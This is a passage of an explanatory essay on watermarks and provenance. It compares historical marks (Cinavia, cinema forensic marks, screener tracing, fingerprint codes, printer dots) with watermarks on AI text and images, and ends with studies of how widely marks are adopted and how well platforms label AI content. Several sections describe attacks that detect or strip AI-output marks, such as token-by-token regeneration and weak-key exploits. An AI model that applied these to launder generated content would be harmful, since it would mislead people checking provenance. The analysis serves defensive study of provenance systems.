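Pictures have much more room for a hidden mark. Stable Diffusion, for example, starts a 512 by 512 picture from 16,384 random numbers, each equally likely to be positive or negative. A developer can take all of these signs from a codeword without introducing errors. Errors appear only when people edit the picture or when the detector runs the generator backwards to estimate the starting numbers.

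But Wang and colleagues also found that the codes were much less secure at practical sizes than the theory suggests. Cryptographers usually want the best attack to take at least 2¹²⁸ operations. One attack could detect a mark with about 2²² operations, or four million, which is trivial for a computer. For the image scheme, detection always took fewer than 2⁴⁶ operations, and removal fewer than 2⁶⁰. In tests on DeepSeek and Stable Diffusion, both detection attacks succeeded every time at some settings. One of them exploited weak keys. The text scheme's key generator produced such keys nearly every time when checks covered only three or four positions.

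These attacks exploit a public key that lets anyone add a mark, so a developer that kept the key secret would be harder to attack. Even then, Christ and Gunn note, anyone with enough codewords can search for short checks directly. Wang and colleagues propose larger checks and a better key generator, but calculate that full protection against their removal attack would need codewords of more than 16 million digits. They took the longest output of current language models to be 32,768 tokens.

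*Reject and Report* (2026) marks pictures using separate keys for the signs and the sizes of the numbers in the starting noise. It proves that, if the mark's cryptographic components are secure, the mark is undetectable even to someone who chooses each new prompt after studying the earlier pictures.

### When the warden alters everything

A mark may be removable even if it is provably undetectable. If Alice can change a picture slightly without anyone noticing, so can Willie. Anderson and Petitcolas conclude that if he knows every place where she could hide something, and can separate those places from the picture itself, he can fill them all with noise without finding out whether she hid anything.

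Alice can still get a message through if Willie may change only some of the places and the key hides from him which ones she used. Suppose he replaces a fifth of the digits at random. Half of the replacements match the old digits by chance, so 10 per cent of her digits are wrong. An ideal error-correcting code could still carry about 0.53 bits per digit. If he replaces all the digits, the code can carry nothing.

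In 2003 Pierre Moulin and Joseph O'Sullivan analysed this contest as a game. The person hiding the message may change the content by a limited amount, and the attacker may then change it by another limited amount. The capacity is the largest payload per pixel that survives the best permitted attack. For an idealised picture that varies far more than either side may change it, the capacity is approximately

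½ log₂(1 + *h*/*w*) bits per pixel,

where *h* is the hider's average squared change and *w* is the attacker's. If both may change each pixel by one brightness step, half a bit per pixel survives. If the attacker may change it by four steps, *w* is 16 and the capacity is about 0.044 bits. That is still almost 2,900 bits in a 256 by 256 picture, far more than the 136 bits that SynthID-O carries. In this idealised case, the detector doesn't even need the original picture to achieve the full capacity. The capacity falls to zero only when the attacker may change the picture so much that nothing of it need remain.

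The weakness of this result is that it measures change pixel by pixel. StirMark and regeneration can exceed the game's limit on *w* and still produce a picture that people will accept. The impossibility theorem of Zhang and colleagues covers attackers who have no such limit and only need to preserve quality.

The proofs for pseudorandom codes have a similar gap, because they assume a limit on the number of wrong digits in the codeword, and a paraphrase can change most of the words in a text. Christ and colleagues proved that a user can defeat any undetectable text mark if the service lets users specify how a response begins. The user requests one token at a time, supplying the text so far with each request. Because the mark is undetectable, each token must have nearly the same probabilities as in the unmarked model, so the finished text is unmarked. At GPT-4's 2023 prices, an 8,000-token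 text would have cost about $960 this way, compared with $0.48 for an ordinary request.

### Messages in what people notice

Scott Craver, who later helped break the SDMI and BOWS marks, proposed hiding messages in features that people plainly perceive, which an active warden limited to minor changes could not alter. He called this a supraliminal channel. Alice might send a home video in which the colour of a passing car stands for part of her message. Willie, the warden, can add noise to every pixel without affecting the message, but to remove it he would have to change the car's colour.

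Such a channel carries very little information, but it can be enough to send a short key. In one of Anderson and Petitcolas's schemes, Alice sends a long message that Willie can damage but not destroy, then gives Bob the key needed to find it. Willie must not be able to alter the key, so Anderson and Petitcolas suggest that Alice might hide it in her comments on radio programmes.

An AI developer could apply a similar idea by using a key to choose between equally good facts, examples or arguments. If an essay contained 20 such choices, each between two equally likely options, an unmarked essay would match all 20 by chance about once in a million. Rewording the essay would not change these choices. But a short answer has few such choices, and a detailed prompt leaves fewer. The mark would also survive only if the attacker needed to keep the content.

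### How far the theory applies to provenance

Anthropic and Google mark their outputs openly, so the square root law does not limit how much information they can safely include. They can accept a mark that outsiders could detect by comparing thousands of outputs, as long as each output is still good. Christ and Gunn agree that undetectability is essential for steganography but less clearly necessary for watermarks.

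They value undetectability mainly because it guarantees quality. If a marked model refused dangerous requests less often than the original, a test that measured refusals would detect the mark. An undetectable mark therefore cannot cause changes of the kind Lasso Security reported, at least none that anyone could feasibly measure without the key. Comparing average user ratings cannot give as much assurance. The guarantee covers only differences from the same model's unmarked output, so people may still recognise AI writing by its style.

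Undetectability also protects against attacks that begin by learning the mark, such as averaging many pictures or estimating green lists from thousands of answers. A classifier like the one Bulychev and colleagues trained to detect marks could do no better than guessing if the mark were undetectable. But undetectability doesn't protect against someone who paraphrases a text without checking whether it has a mark.

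The entropy requirement applies unchanged to provenance. Steganographers can wait for a better opportunity to send a message, but an AI service has to answer the question it receives, even if that question has only one right answer.

Keeping the key secret is more of a problem for provenance than for steganography, because many people need to read the mark, not just Bob. If the developer publishes the key, any effect the mark has on quality is still related to the key, but attackers gain a detector. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, 2023) offers a partial solution. Its software regenerates short stretches of text until a calculation on each gives the next digits of a digital signature, much as Alice rewrites her sentences. Only the developer can create the signature, and anyone can verify it with a public key.

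*Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* (2026) instead describes a scheme in which different people get different detection keys, each of which works only for outputs that meet certain conditions. A developer could give a school a key for one kind of output and a newsroom a key for another. For outputs that don't meet its conditions, a key gives its holder no feasible way to detect the mark or to remove it with small changes.

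## Watermarks that stayed in use

Since February 2012, every new Blu-ray player has had to look for a public watermark meant to stop copying, according to Philips' *What is Cinavia from Verance and how does it work?* (2017). Felten's team had predicted in 2001 that no such watermark would succeed. Cinemas still mark the films they show, and colour laser printers have marked their pages since the 1980s. Attackers have defeated some of these marks, but the owners kept using them.

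### Cinavia

Cinavia is a watermark from Verance, which also made an earlier mark included in the SDMI challenge. It hides about 3 bits in every 15 seconds of a film's soundtrack. This low rate allows each bit to be spread over a lot of sound, which helps the mark survive compression and even recording through a microphone.

Copyright owners add Cinavia codes, and Blu-ray players read them when they play or copy a video, according to Cinavia's website. One code marks a film for professional equipment, such as cinema projectors. A home player that finds this code stops, because the disc is probably a camcorder recording. Another code marks a film released to consumers. If the player finds it without the matching key from AACS, the encryption system for Blu-ray discs, it treats the disc as an unauthorised copy and mutes the sound. A home video with a commercial soundtrack in the background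 can trigger the same response.

As with other copy-control marks, the people who gain from removing Cinavia have a detector at home. In 2009 a programmer published free software that found and neutralised Verance's older DVD-Audio mark. From 2013 several software companies exploited faults in players to suppress Cinavia's warnings, but this left the mark in place. In August 2013 the makers of DVD-Ranger described a tool that found and cut out the marked parts of a soundtrack. The cuts left audible gaps, which further processing could try to fill.

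Cinavia also has no effect on a device without its detector. The companies behind AACS, which include Sony, Panasonic, Disney and Warner Bros., can require the detector in Blu-ray players but not in all software that plays video. ClearPlay, which sells players that skip scenes parents may object to, tells customers it cannot fix muted films because AACS controls the Cinavia software.

Verance lists Cinavia as a required part of content protection for Blu-ray and 4K films. The film industry therefore kept the mark, but that doesn't show that it prevents much copying. Verance had reason to keep selling it because, in 2012, player manufacturers paid between $10,000 and $300,000 for a licence and distributors paid 4 cents per marked disc. Felten's team was probably right if success means keeping copies off the internet, though wrong if staying in use is enough.

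### Tracing a leak to a cinema

Forensic marks do not stop anyone from playing a film, so only investigators need a detector. In digital cinemas, the projection equipment adds the mark during the show. DCI's *Digital Cinema System Specification*, a standard written for the Hollywood studios, has the sealed unit that decrypts the film mark both picture and sound before releasing them. The unit continuously monitors itself for tampering, and if it detects an intrusion, it stops working and erases its keys. Cinema staff who wanted an unmarked copy would therefore have to break into the hardware that protects the film. The film's owner can switch marking off for a particular cinema when issuing the decryption key, according to *Forensic Marking*, a discussion on a forum for cinema software.

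The mark repeats at least 35 bits in every five minutes of film. Sixteen of these bits record the time to within 15 minutes. Their 65,536 possible values are enough to cover a year, which has 35,040 quarter-hours. The other 19 bits can distinguish about 524,000 locations.

A camcorder recording is usually tilted, cropped and stretched, which would misalign many picture marks. Philips avoided this problem in a 2003 design by hiding the mark only in changes over time, since stretching the picture does not affect the order of the frames.

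British investigators regularly trace recordings to a particular screen and time of day. In May 2021 they traced two copies of a new film to two London cinemas six miles apart and found that the same person had recorded both, according to TorrentFreak's *Pirate Movie Cammers Plagued UK Cinemas After COVID Shut Them Down*. In 2022 they traced several copies to two cinemas in Liverpool. TorrentFreak's *UK Pirate Movie Cammers Thwarted 104 Times in 2024, Seven Arrested* reports that no further leak from a British or Irish cinema appeared until May 2024. That leak was only a soundtrack, recorded in Glasgow and combined with a picture recorded in Mexico, and investigators soon had two suspects.

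These reports credit "film forensics" without mentioning watermarks, though the cinema mark is meant to identify the screen and time. The mark does not identify the person holding the camera, but investigators can use security cameras and ticket bookings to do so. The small number of leaks is also weak evidence that marks deter people, because cinemas train staff to catch people recording and reward those who do, and films now leave cinemas so soon that a poor recording is worth less.

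### The Caridi case

Studios also send awards voters copies of new films, called "screeners". For the 2004 Academy Awards, some studios put a different watermark on each tape. Investigators found the mark of one recipient, Carmine Caridi, in seven nominated films on the internet. Caridi was an actor who had been an Academy member for about 22 years.

Caridi admitted sending his tapes to Russell Sprague, an acquaintance in Illinois. For at least three years he passed on almost every screener he received, about 60 a year, according to the FBI's *Chicago Man Arrested For Criminal Copyright Infringement* (2004). Sprague converted the VHS tapes to digital files and made DVDs from them. The marks survived the conversion and whatever compression the films went through before they reached the internet. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Illinois Man who Distributed Illegally Copied Movies Pleads Guilty*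 (2004) reports that Sprague pleaded guilty to copyright infringement after copying and distributing more than 200 screeners.

The Academy's board voted unanimously to expel Caridi for breaking a signed agreement, according to TV Technology's *Academy boots actor involved in screener controversy*. That November a court ordered him to pay Columbia Pictures and Warner Bros. more than $600,000, Rotten Tomatoes reported in *Former Academy Member Fined $600K* (2004). Caridi said that Sprague had put the films online without his knowledge. The watermark could not confirm or refute this, because it showed only whose tapes had been copied. But Caridi had promised not to pass the tapes on at all, so the studios did not have to prove who uploaded the films.

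### When recipients combine their copies

Caridi leaked his tapes alone, but several recipients working together could compare their copies, an attack called collusion. The colluders find part of the mark wherever their copies differ, and can choose either version there. They can't detect any part of the mark that is the same in all their copies.

Even with a perfect record of who received which copy, a studio may not be able to identify a colluder with certainty. Suppose three customers have differently marked copies, and at every point a pirated film matches the version that at least two of them received. Any two of the customers could have made it, by using the shared version where their copies agree and the version that matches the third customer's where they differ. No customer belongs to all three pairs, so the studio cannot be sure that any particular customer took part. *On the Saddle-point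 Solution and the Large-Coalition Asymptotics of Fingerprinting Games* (2010) cites a general proof by Dan Boneh and James Shaw that no fixed binary code can rule out errors. The studio therefore has to assign the marks partly at random and accept a small risk of accusing an innocent customer.

Tardos (2003), in *Optimal Probabilistic Fingerprint Codes*, described a code that keeps this risk low and is as short as possible apart from a constant factor. It works as follows:

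1. For each marked position in the film, the studio secretly chooses a probability *p*, usually close to 0 or 1.
2. Each customer's copy gets a 1 in that position with probability *p*, and otherwise a 0.
3. When a pirated copy appears, the studio looks at the positions where it has a 1. A customer who also had a 1 there gains √((1 − *p*)/*p*) points, and a customer who had a 0 loses √(*p*/(1 − *p*)).
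4. The studio accuses anyone whose total exceeds a threshold.

If *p* is 0.1, a customer with a 1 gains 3 points and a customer with a 0 loses a third of a point. An innocent customer's score changes by 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × ⅓ = 0 on average. But a 1 in the pirated copy must have come from at least one colluder, so the colluders' scores tend to rise.

The combined score of *c* colluders grows in proportion to the code's length, *m*, so their average score is proportional to *m*/*c*. An innocent customer's score varies by chance, typically by an amount proportional to √*m*. For the colluders to stand out, *m*/*c* has to be several times larger than √*m*. The code's length therefore has to grow with *c*², so twice as many colluders require a code four times as long.

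Tardos's original formula is

*m* = 100*c*²⌈ln(1/*ε*)⌉,

where *ε* is the chance of accusing a particular innocent customer and the brackets mean rounding up. For five colluders and an error of one in a million, ln(1/*ε*) is 13.8, which rounds up to 14. The code then needs 100 × 25 × 14 = 35,000 bits. Škorić, Vladimirova and colleagues (2006), in *Tardos fingerprinting is better than we thought*, note that Tardos's proof covers only codes designed for seven or more colluders. Seven would require 68,600 bits.

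A film is far too short to hold the original code. Škorić and colleagues give a typical rate of seven bits per minute, the same as the cinema mark's, so a two-hour film holds 840 bits. They calculated that a code about five times shorter should usually work, assuming that customers' scores follow a bell curve. *Optimal symmetric Tardos traitor tracing schemes* (2011) proved that, in practical cases, codes 4 to 10 times shorter than the original are secure. *Discrete Distributions in the Tardos Scheme, Revisited* (2013) reports that, for very large groups of colluders, later work reduced the constant from 100 to 4.93, and that no code can bring it below 2.

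The table applies these constants to the example of five colluders. The last three rows are rough guides because their constants hold for large groups.

| Code | Constant | Bits needed | Video needed at 7 bits per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tardos's original | 100 | 35,000 | 83 hours |
| Škorić and colleagues' estimate | 19.7 | 6,800 | 16 hours |
| Later codes | 4.93 | 1,700 | 4 hours |
| Theoretical minimum | 2 | 690 | 1.6 hours |

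If the same people keep leaking, a studio can make up for the limited space in each film by combining evidence from several. Sixty two-hour films, roughly what Caridi passed on in a year, could carry about 50,000 bits at this rate. The studio can also tolerate missing a group of colluders on one film if it has a good chance of catching them on a later one.

Collusion is less of a threat to marks on AI outputs because two users of an AI service rarely receive the same picture with different marks.

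### Yellow dots on printed pages

Many colour laser printers add a pattern of yellow dots to each page. The dots are about a tenth of a millimetre wide, and people rarely notice them on white paper. They can record the printer's serial number and the date and time of printing. One common pattern repeats about 150 times on an A4 page, so a small piece of the page may be enough to read it.

According to EFF, manufacturers developed such codes at the request of the US Secret Service, which wanted to trace counterfeit money. The public learned of them only in 2004. Xerox had said that only the Secret Service could read its code. EFF's *Tiny Dots Show Where and When You Made Your Print* describes how a small team decoded it in 2005 by comparing test pages that supporters sent in. The code's secrecy depended on no outsider studying it, and Kerckhoffs advised against relying on that kind of secrecy.

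Dissidents and whistleblowers, as well as counterfeiters, might want to remove the dots. EFF warned that governments could use them to find dissidents who print leaflets. TU Dresden's *Yellow dots identify printers* (2018) presents a tool by Timo Richter and Stephan Escher that reads the dots and can scramble them to protect whistleblowers. They had studied 1,286 pages from 141 printers by 18 manufacturers. Sophos News (2018) reports that they and their colleagues found four kinds of pattern.

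Reality Winner, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, leaked a classified document, and journalists published a copy that still had the printer's tracking dots on it. A security company showed that anyone could use the dots to identify the printer and the date of printing. TU Dresden repeats reports that the dots identified Winner, but Sophos News says they were possibly one of many clues.

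Printer manufacturers apparently still add tracking codes to printed pages. In 2017 EFF added a warning to its *List of Printers Which Do or Do Not Display Tracking Dots* that all recent colour laser printers probably add some kind of tracking code, though not always yellow dots. *Analysis of Printer Watermarking Techniques* (Schneier, 2014) cites an account that no law required companies to track users this way or prevented them from stopping.

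The dots remained useful even though the code was public. In January 2025 collectors examined Pokémon cards that sellers had presented as prototypes from 1995 and 1996. A grading company had certified the cards as authentic, but the dots on many of them gave a printing date in 2024. Whoever printed those cards could have looked up how the dots work but evidently had not, or had not thought of them. The case resembles AI provenance because members of the public used a hidden mark to find out where an item came from. The check worked only because the printer had added the dots without the forgers noticing.

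### Marks that few people want to remove

Broadcasters use watermarks where removing them brings little benefit. In audience measurement, a radio station adds an inaudible code to its sound, and volunteers carry meters that record which codes they pick up. A station that removed its code would lose listeners from its ratings. In broadcast monitoring, an advertiser marks a commercial so that receivers can automatically check whether stations aired it. A station might gain by forging the mark to charge for a commercial it never aired, but removing the mark would only make the station appear to have broken its contract.

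A watermark that carries data to a receiver has to survive ordinary transmission, but not necessarily an attack. ATSC's *Video Watermark Emission* (2016), an American television standard for sending data to receivers inside the picture, states that the mark is not meant to resist tampering. It also allows for companies between the broadcaster and the viewer to erase the mark deliberately. A watermark may therefore work well for years even if anyone can remove it.

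### Recognising copies without a mark

Fingerprinting took over much of the online copyright enforcement that the music industry had wanted watermarks to do. YouTube introduced its system, Content ID, in 2007. Copyright owners supply reference copies of their songs and films, and YouTube's software compares each upload with descriptions of those copies. When it finds a match, the owner can block the video, take the advertising revenue or just monitor how many people watch it.

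Fingerprinting works on recordings that were released without a watermark, whereas SDMI had to allow for all the unmarked music already in circulation. Fingerprinting does not change the sound, and only the platform has to install anything. An uploader can still distort a song until the software no longer matches it, and can upload each version to check whether the distortion was enough.

Every copy of a film matches the same fingerprint, so fingerprinting cannot show which recipient leaked a copy. Studios therefore still need watermarks to trace leaks. Fingerprinting also requires reference copies, which copyright owners already have. AI developers would have to log their outputs to use it, and the EU's code of practice on marking AI content also covers such logging.

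### How AI provenance compares

Studios can keep their detectors private, but more people need access to a detector if the public is to use a mark to check where something came from. Printer dots show that a mark can stay useful after anyone can read it, as long as many of the people it exposes don't think to check for it.

People are less likely to be unaware of a watermark on AI outputs. The FBI described the screener watermark as new, and Caridi had been giving tapes away for years before he was caught. AI developers announce their marks, and European law requires them, so a careful propagandist will expect to find one. Far more people could also try to remove an AI mark than receive screeners, but most have no reason to, and some who do will not bother. This helps AI developers in roughly the way that people's ignorance of the watermark helped the studios.

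Control over devices carries over only in part to AI outputs. A company that runs its model on its own servers controls the marking at least as firmly as a studio controls a cinema's projection unit, but it has no such control over the phones and programs people use to edit or view the result. Cinavia's history suggests that if only some platforms check for marks, the check can work well on those platforms and have no effect elsewhere.

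A tracing mark can also help catch a persistent leaker even if it often fails. If Sprague had had a 90 per cent chance of removing the mark from each film, his chance of clearing all 60 films from one year would have been about 1 in 560. A developer that filters its training data can likewise accept many missed items. But someone who wants to pass off a single AI picture as a photograph needs to remove only one mark, and the same method would give them a 90 per cent chance of doing so.

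When the studios found a mark, they knew whom to hold responsible, because they had a list of recipients who had signed an agreement. Claude's text mark does not identify the user, so a school or newspaper cannot use it to tell who is responsible. Adding users' identities would make the marks a stronger deterrent, but it would also expose people with good reasons for anonymity, as the printer dots do, and make a successful forgery much more harmful.

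## Unmarked content and the meaning of a missing mark

A detector can find a watermark only if somebody added one. Anyone who wants unmarked content can therefore get it from a source that doesn't add marks, without using any of the attacks described so far. The music and film industries faced this problem from the start, because their customers already owned discs without watermarks and machines that didn't check for them.

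### Old discs and players

SDMI had to decide what its players would do with unmarked music. The Register's *Anti-MP3 scheme back-tracks on CD compatibility* (1999) reports that details emerged in May 1999 of a plan for players to eventually reject all music without SDMI's protection, including people's existing CDs. About two weeks later, a source close to the group said players would accept unmarked music after all. TWICE described the same rule for the second phase of SDMI's software. People could keep using their CDs, but the players would also accept illegal copies of any song released before marking began. The Register still thought the plan made some sense, because most pirated files were of recent music and future releases would carry the mark.

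Film studios had a similar problem with equipment. *Copy Protection for DVD Video* (Bloom, Cox and colleagues, 1999) describes the plan for copy-control watermarks, which were harder to strip than copying rules in a file's header. "Compliant" recorders would follow the copying rules in the marks, and compliant players would not play a "never copy" film from a home-recorded disc. Other machines would ignore the marks. To give manufacturers a reason to comply, the studios scrambled their discs and licensed the means of unscrambling them only to companies that accepted the rest of the system.

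This would have meant that legal discs played only on compliant machines and illegal copies only on the others. A customer could buy one machine of each kind. The licences could forbid a machine that played both, but Bloom and colleagues admitted that nobody could enforce this on personal computers. They gave the system's motto as "keeping honest people honest" and said the system would work only if most recorders on the market complied.

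The Hollywood studios also worried about the "analogue hole". Their trade association's *Content Protection Status Report III* (MPAA, 2002) uses this term for the conversion of a protected digital film to analogue form and back to digital, for example by recording its sound from a loudspeaker. Encryption doesn't survive the conversion, but a watermark can, so the studios wanted players and disc drives to check for one. In the summer of 2002 the board in charge of DVD copy protection failed to choose a watermark. The decision had to be unanimous, and although most directors supported the proposed watermark, the two from the computer industry voted against it.

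### One clean copy

Even if nearly every machine had complied, a few people would still have been able to make clean copies. Biddle, England and colleagues, in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, argued in 2002 that this was enough to defeat copy control. The "darknet" was their name for all the ways in which people share copies, from file-sharing services to discs passed between friends. Their argument has three assumptions:

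1. Some users will get any widely sold work in a form they can copy.
2. People will copy a work if they can and if it interests them.
3. Fast connections link these people to one another.

The first assumption is hard to avoid when a work has many buyers. Suppose a million people buy a film and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of making a clean copy. The chance that nobody succeeds is (1 − 0.00001)^1,000,000, or about 1 in 22,000. If better protection cuts each buyer's chance to 1 in a million, there is still a 63 per cent chance that at least one person succeeds. A copy can also leak before the studio has protected it.

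Biddle and colleagues, who worked at Microsoft, expected lawsuits to close some file-sharing services, as they had closed Napster. But they thought copies would still spread through overlapping groups of friends, and that popular works would need very few people to pass them on. Their conclusion depends on how well these groups connect. If people shared only within isolated groups, even weak protection would work well.

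They also explained why compulsory watermark detectors would not help. A player with a detector can do less than one without it, so manufacturers would install detectors only if the law required them. PC owners could replace a software detector. A hardware detector could become useless within days of its release, although people expect to keep such equipment for years. Cinavia partly overcame the commercial objection through the licence for Blu-ray players.

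### Why deceivers need something different

A person who wants to deceive people with a fake picture of a flood has an easier task in one respect than a film pirate. The pirate needs a copy of a particular film, and the studio can at least try to mark every copy it releases. The deceiver can use any generator that makes convincing floods, so a company that marks its own pictures perfectly does not reduce the supply of unmarked ones.

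One unmarked AI picture does much less damage to a provenance scheme than one clean copy of a film does to copy control. Everyone who wants the film can use the clean copy instead of a marked one, while an unmarked picture leaves the marks on millions of other AI pictures intact. A generator that doesn't mark its output is more like the clean copy, since one person can release it for everybody to use. Anyone who wants to deceive can then use it, but most people have no reason to choose a generator for its lack of marks.

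The two systems also need to treat unmarked items differently. SDMI's players could take a missing mark as permission to play a song. A reader who takes a missing mark as proof that a photograph is genuine will often be wrong, especially if few AI systems add marks.

### How many image generators add marks

For *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025), Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig examined 50 widely used image generators before the EU's marking requirement took effect. They generated at least two pictures with each, one of a PhD student and one meant as an obvious deepfake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They checked the pictures for visible labels, informative metadata and watermarks, and read each provider's documentation.

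| Type of system | Systems tested | With a machine-readable mark | With a visible label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company uses its own model | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| App or website uses another company's model through an online connection | 15 | 6 | 3 |
| Model or app hosted on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| App or website uses a model it does not name | 15 | 3 | 4 |
| All | 50 | 19 (38%) | 9 (18%) |

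Only four systems always applied a visible label. The other five let users remove it, in some cases by paying for a subscription.

Most of the machine-readable marks were easy to lose. Twelve systems used metadata, which a screenshot does not preserve, and only eight (16 per cent) used a watermark. Five of those eight did not mark every picture. Rijsbosch and colleagues could have missed some watermarks, because they had detectors for only two kinds, Google's and one from an open-source library.

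These are percentages of systems, not pictures. ChatGPT and Gemini both marked their pictures and presumably make far more of them than a little-known phone app, so the marked share of all AI pictures may have been well above 38 per cent. Coverage has probably improved since the study. ChatGPT's pictures had only signed metadata then, but Google's detector now also recognises watermarks from OpenAI.

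A mark helps little if people can't check for it. In August 2026 the online publication Indicator reported that it found detectors for only six of thirteen companies and fooled all but one of the detectors.

The study's clearest finding is that watermarks are often missing from apps built on a model whose developer uses them. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs, two developers of open image models, watermark at least some of their pictures, but Rijsbosch and colleagues found no such watermark in many of the systems that used these companies' models. The researchers suggest that big companies add marks partly for their own benefit, since many run social networks or search engines and need to keep AI pictures out of their training data. Small app makers gain little from marking pictures, and their customers may prefer them unmarked.

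### Models that anyone can run

A company that releases its model's parameters gives up control over marking. Srinivasan (2024), in *Detecting AI fingerprints*, notes that developers can neither see nor control what an open model produces on somebody else's computer. Marking is often a separate step after generation, and whoever runs the model can skip it. They can also leave out text marks such as SynthID-Text, because the software that draws each token adds them, not the model's parameters.

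Rijsbosch and colleagues would prefer developers to build the mark into the model, so that app makers would have to remove it deliberately instead of having to add it. They point to work by Meta and others on marks that an image model adds as it generates a picture. One result was Stable Signature, which retrains the last part of an image generator, which produces the pixels, so that its pictures come out marked without a separate step.

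This would help when app makers forget or don't bother to add a mark. A determined person could still retrain or replace that part of the generator, because the parameters are open. The mark is also no harder to remove from a finished picture, and Stable Signature was among the weakest schemes in the tests by Bulychev and colleagues. A developer could similarly train a language model to write marked text by itself, but further training on unmarked text would probably weaken the marking.

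Open models released without a built-in mark also remain in circulation, and nobody can recall them. Like the CDs people already owned in 1999, they keep working whatever the industry does next.

Open language models are only months behind closed ones, which shouldn't give developers of closed models much comfort. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026 the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several earlier open models were about two to six months behind when they came out.

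So a propagandist who wants to avoid Claude's text mark can use an open model about as capable as the best closed ones were in early September. The loss in capability is small, and for many kinds of deception it doesn't matter, because a fake review or a scam email doesn't need the best model. Raschka's figures do not cover image or video generators, where the gap between open and closed models could be larger or smaller. In any medium, the gap matters less once open models can produce fakes that convince their intended audience.

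Governments do not need open models to produce unmarked content. EFF points out that states can develop their own generative AI and that a state running a disinformation campaign is unlikely to mark its output.

### What platforms show

Most people never run a detector and see only the labels that a platform displays. Indicator tested these labels in October 2025 by posting AI pictures and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of 516 posts, or 33 per cent.

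Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 pictures and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, labelling 67 per cent of the posts. YouTube labelled about half and TikTok about a third, while Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 pictures. All three companies had said they mark their pictures, so the platforms would probably have labelled even fewer posts made with tools from less careful companies.

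Platforms fail to label some AI content partly because companies mark it in different ways and platforms do not read all of the marks. IPTC, the body behind a widely used standard for photo metadata, noted that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI in the March test. Instagram recognised some pictures from Meta AI, which comes from the same company, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not recognise them. Platforms could fix this without better watermarks.

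Platforms can also ask users to label their own posts. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling* that Instagram began to put more of this responsibility on its users in December 2026. Hutchinson (2026) also reported in *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* that X was testing automatic detection and labelling of posts that might be AI-generated.

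Evidence from advertising suggests that voluntary disclosure is rare. Resemble AI, a company with its own AI detection technology, examined Facebook and Instagram advertisements from 509 brands and flagged 3,379 files as containing AI media. Only two of them disclosed it (Rijo, 2026, *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use*). Some of the flags may have been wrong. About one file in 11 was flagged, so the company must have checked roughly 37,000, and wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the genuine ones would account for only about 340 of the 3,379. People who set out to deceive are even less likely to label their posts than well-known brands, which have reputations to protect.

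### What a missing mark tells a reader

An example with invented but plausible numbers shows how much a reader can learn from a detector. Suppose that 30 per cent of the items on a website are AI-made and that 60 per cent of those carry a watermark. The detector finds 90 per cent of the marks and wrongly reports one on 0.1 per cent of all other items. Out of 100,000 items, the results would be:

| Detector's result | AI-made | Not AI-made | Share that is AI-made |
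|---|---|---|---|
| Mark found | 16,212 | 70 | 99.6% |
| No mark found | 13,788 | 69,930 | 16% |

A detected mark is therefore strong evidence that an item is AI-made, but a missing mark is only weak evidence that it isn't. Before the check, the odds that an item was AI-made were 3 to 7. The detector finds a mark on 54 per cent of AI-made items and 0.1 per cent of the others, so a detected mark multiplies the odds by about 540. It finds no mark on 46 per cent of AI-made items and 99.9 per cent of the others, so a missing mark only roughly halves the odds. A reader who took every unmarked item as genuine would be wrong roughly one time in six.

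The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | AI-made if a mark is found | AI-made if no mark is found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.6% | 16% |
| Detector finds every mark | 99.6% | 15% |
| 90% of AI items carry a mark | 99.7% | 8% |
| 16% of AI items carry a mark | 98.4% | 27% |
| Removal cuts detection to 10% | 96.3% | 29% |
| Only 1% of all items are AI-made | 84.5% | 0.5% |

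Under these assumptions, a perfect detector would hardly help, because most of the AI items that go undetected never had a mark. Persuading more companies to add marks would help much more. If people removed marks so often that the detector found only 10 per cent of them, a reader would learn almost nothing from a missing mark, which would lower the probability that an item was AI-generated only from 30 to 29 per cent. A detected mark would still be strong evidence that an item was AI-generated, provided that nobody was forging marks.

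The last row matters to people who mostly handle genuine material. If a newsroom's own photographers supplied nearly all its pictures, about 15 per cent of the pictures its detector flagged would be false alarms, even though the detector was no worse than before. A teacher whose students rarely used AI would have much the same problem.

Labels on social media can be less informative than the marks themselves. If 30 per cent of posts were AI-made and a platform labelled 67 per cent of those, as LinkedIn and Pinterest did in Indicator's test, 12 per cent of the unlabelled posts would still be AI-made. At Instagram's rate, the figure would be 27 per cent. Both figures assume the platform never labels a genuine post as AI-made.

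### Honest users and deceivers

These averages combine people who behave very differently. Honest users of AI don't try to avoid marks, and a platform that reads the marks can label their posts even if they forget to. They may resent being labelled when advertisers who use other tools are not.

A missing AI mark does little to show that a photograph is genuine, because so many AI pictures lack one too. People who post genuine photographs need other evidence, such as a signed record from the camera, which EFF considers more workable than marking AI pictures. But most cameras will never produce such a record, so not having one doesn't show that a photograph is fake. For now, most pictures online have neither an AI watermark nor a camera record, and readers have to judge them in other ways.

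Careless deceivers post whatever a popular service gives them. If 95 per cent of their pictures had marks and the other numbers stayed the same, a missing mark would lower the probability of AI origin from 30 to about 6 per cent. Marks can therefore catch a lot of casual deception, such as a fake picture posted as a joke.

People determined to deceive choose a tool that adds no mark, or remove the mark before they post. If none of their fakes has a detectable mark, a missing mark leaves the probability at 30 per cent. The reader usually can't tell which kind of person made a picture, but can consider who would gain from it. A fabricated photograph meant to swing an election or move a share price is more likely to come from somebody who deliberately avoided a mark, so a missing mark is least informative about the pictures that could do the most harm. Srinivasan likewise expected watermarks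 to be useful mainly for managing the output of popular models, and of limited use when the stakes are high.

As more companies add marks, some careless deceivers may learn to look for tools that don't. Marks could then appear on 90 per cent of all AI content but on a much smaller share of deceptive AI content. A journalist who used the 90 per cent figure to judge a suspicious picture without a mark would be too confident that it wasn't made by AI.

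## What the law asks of watermarks

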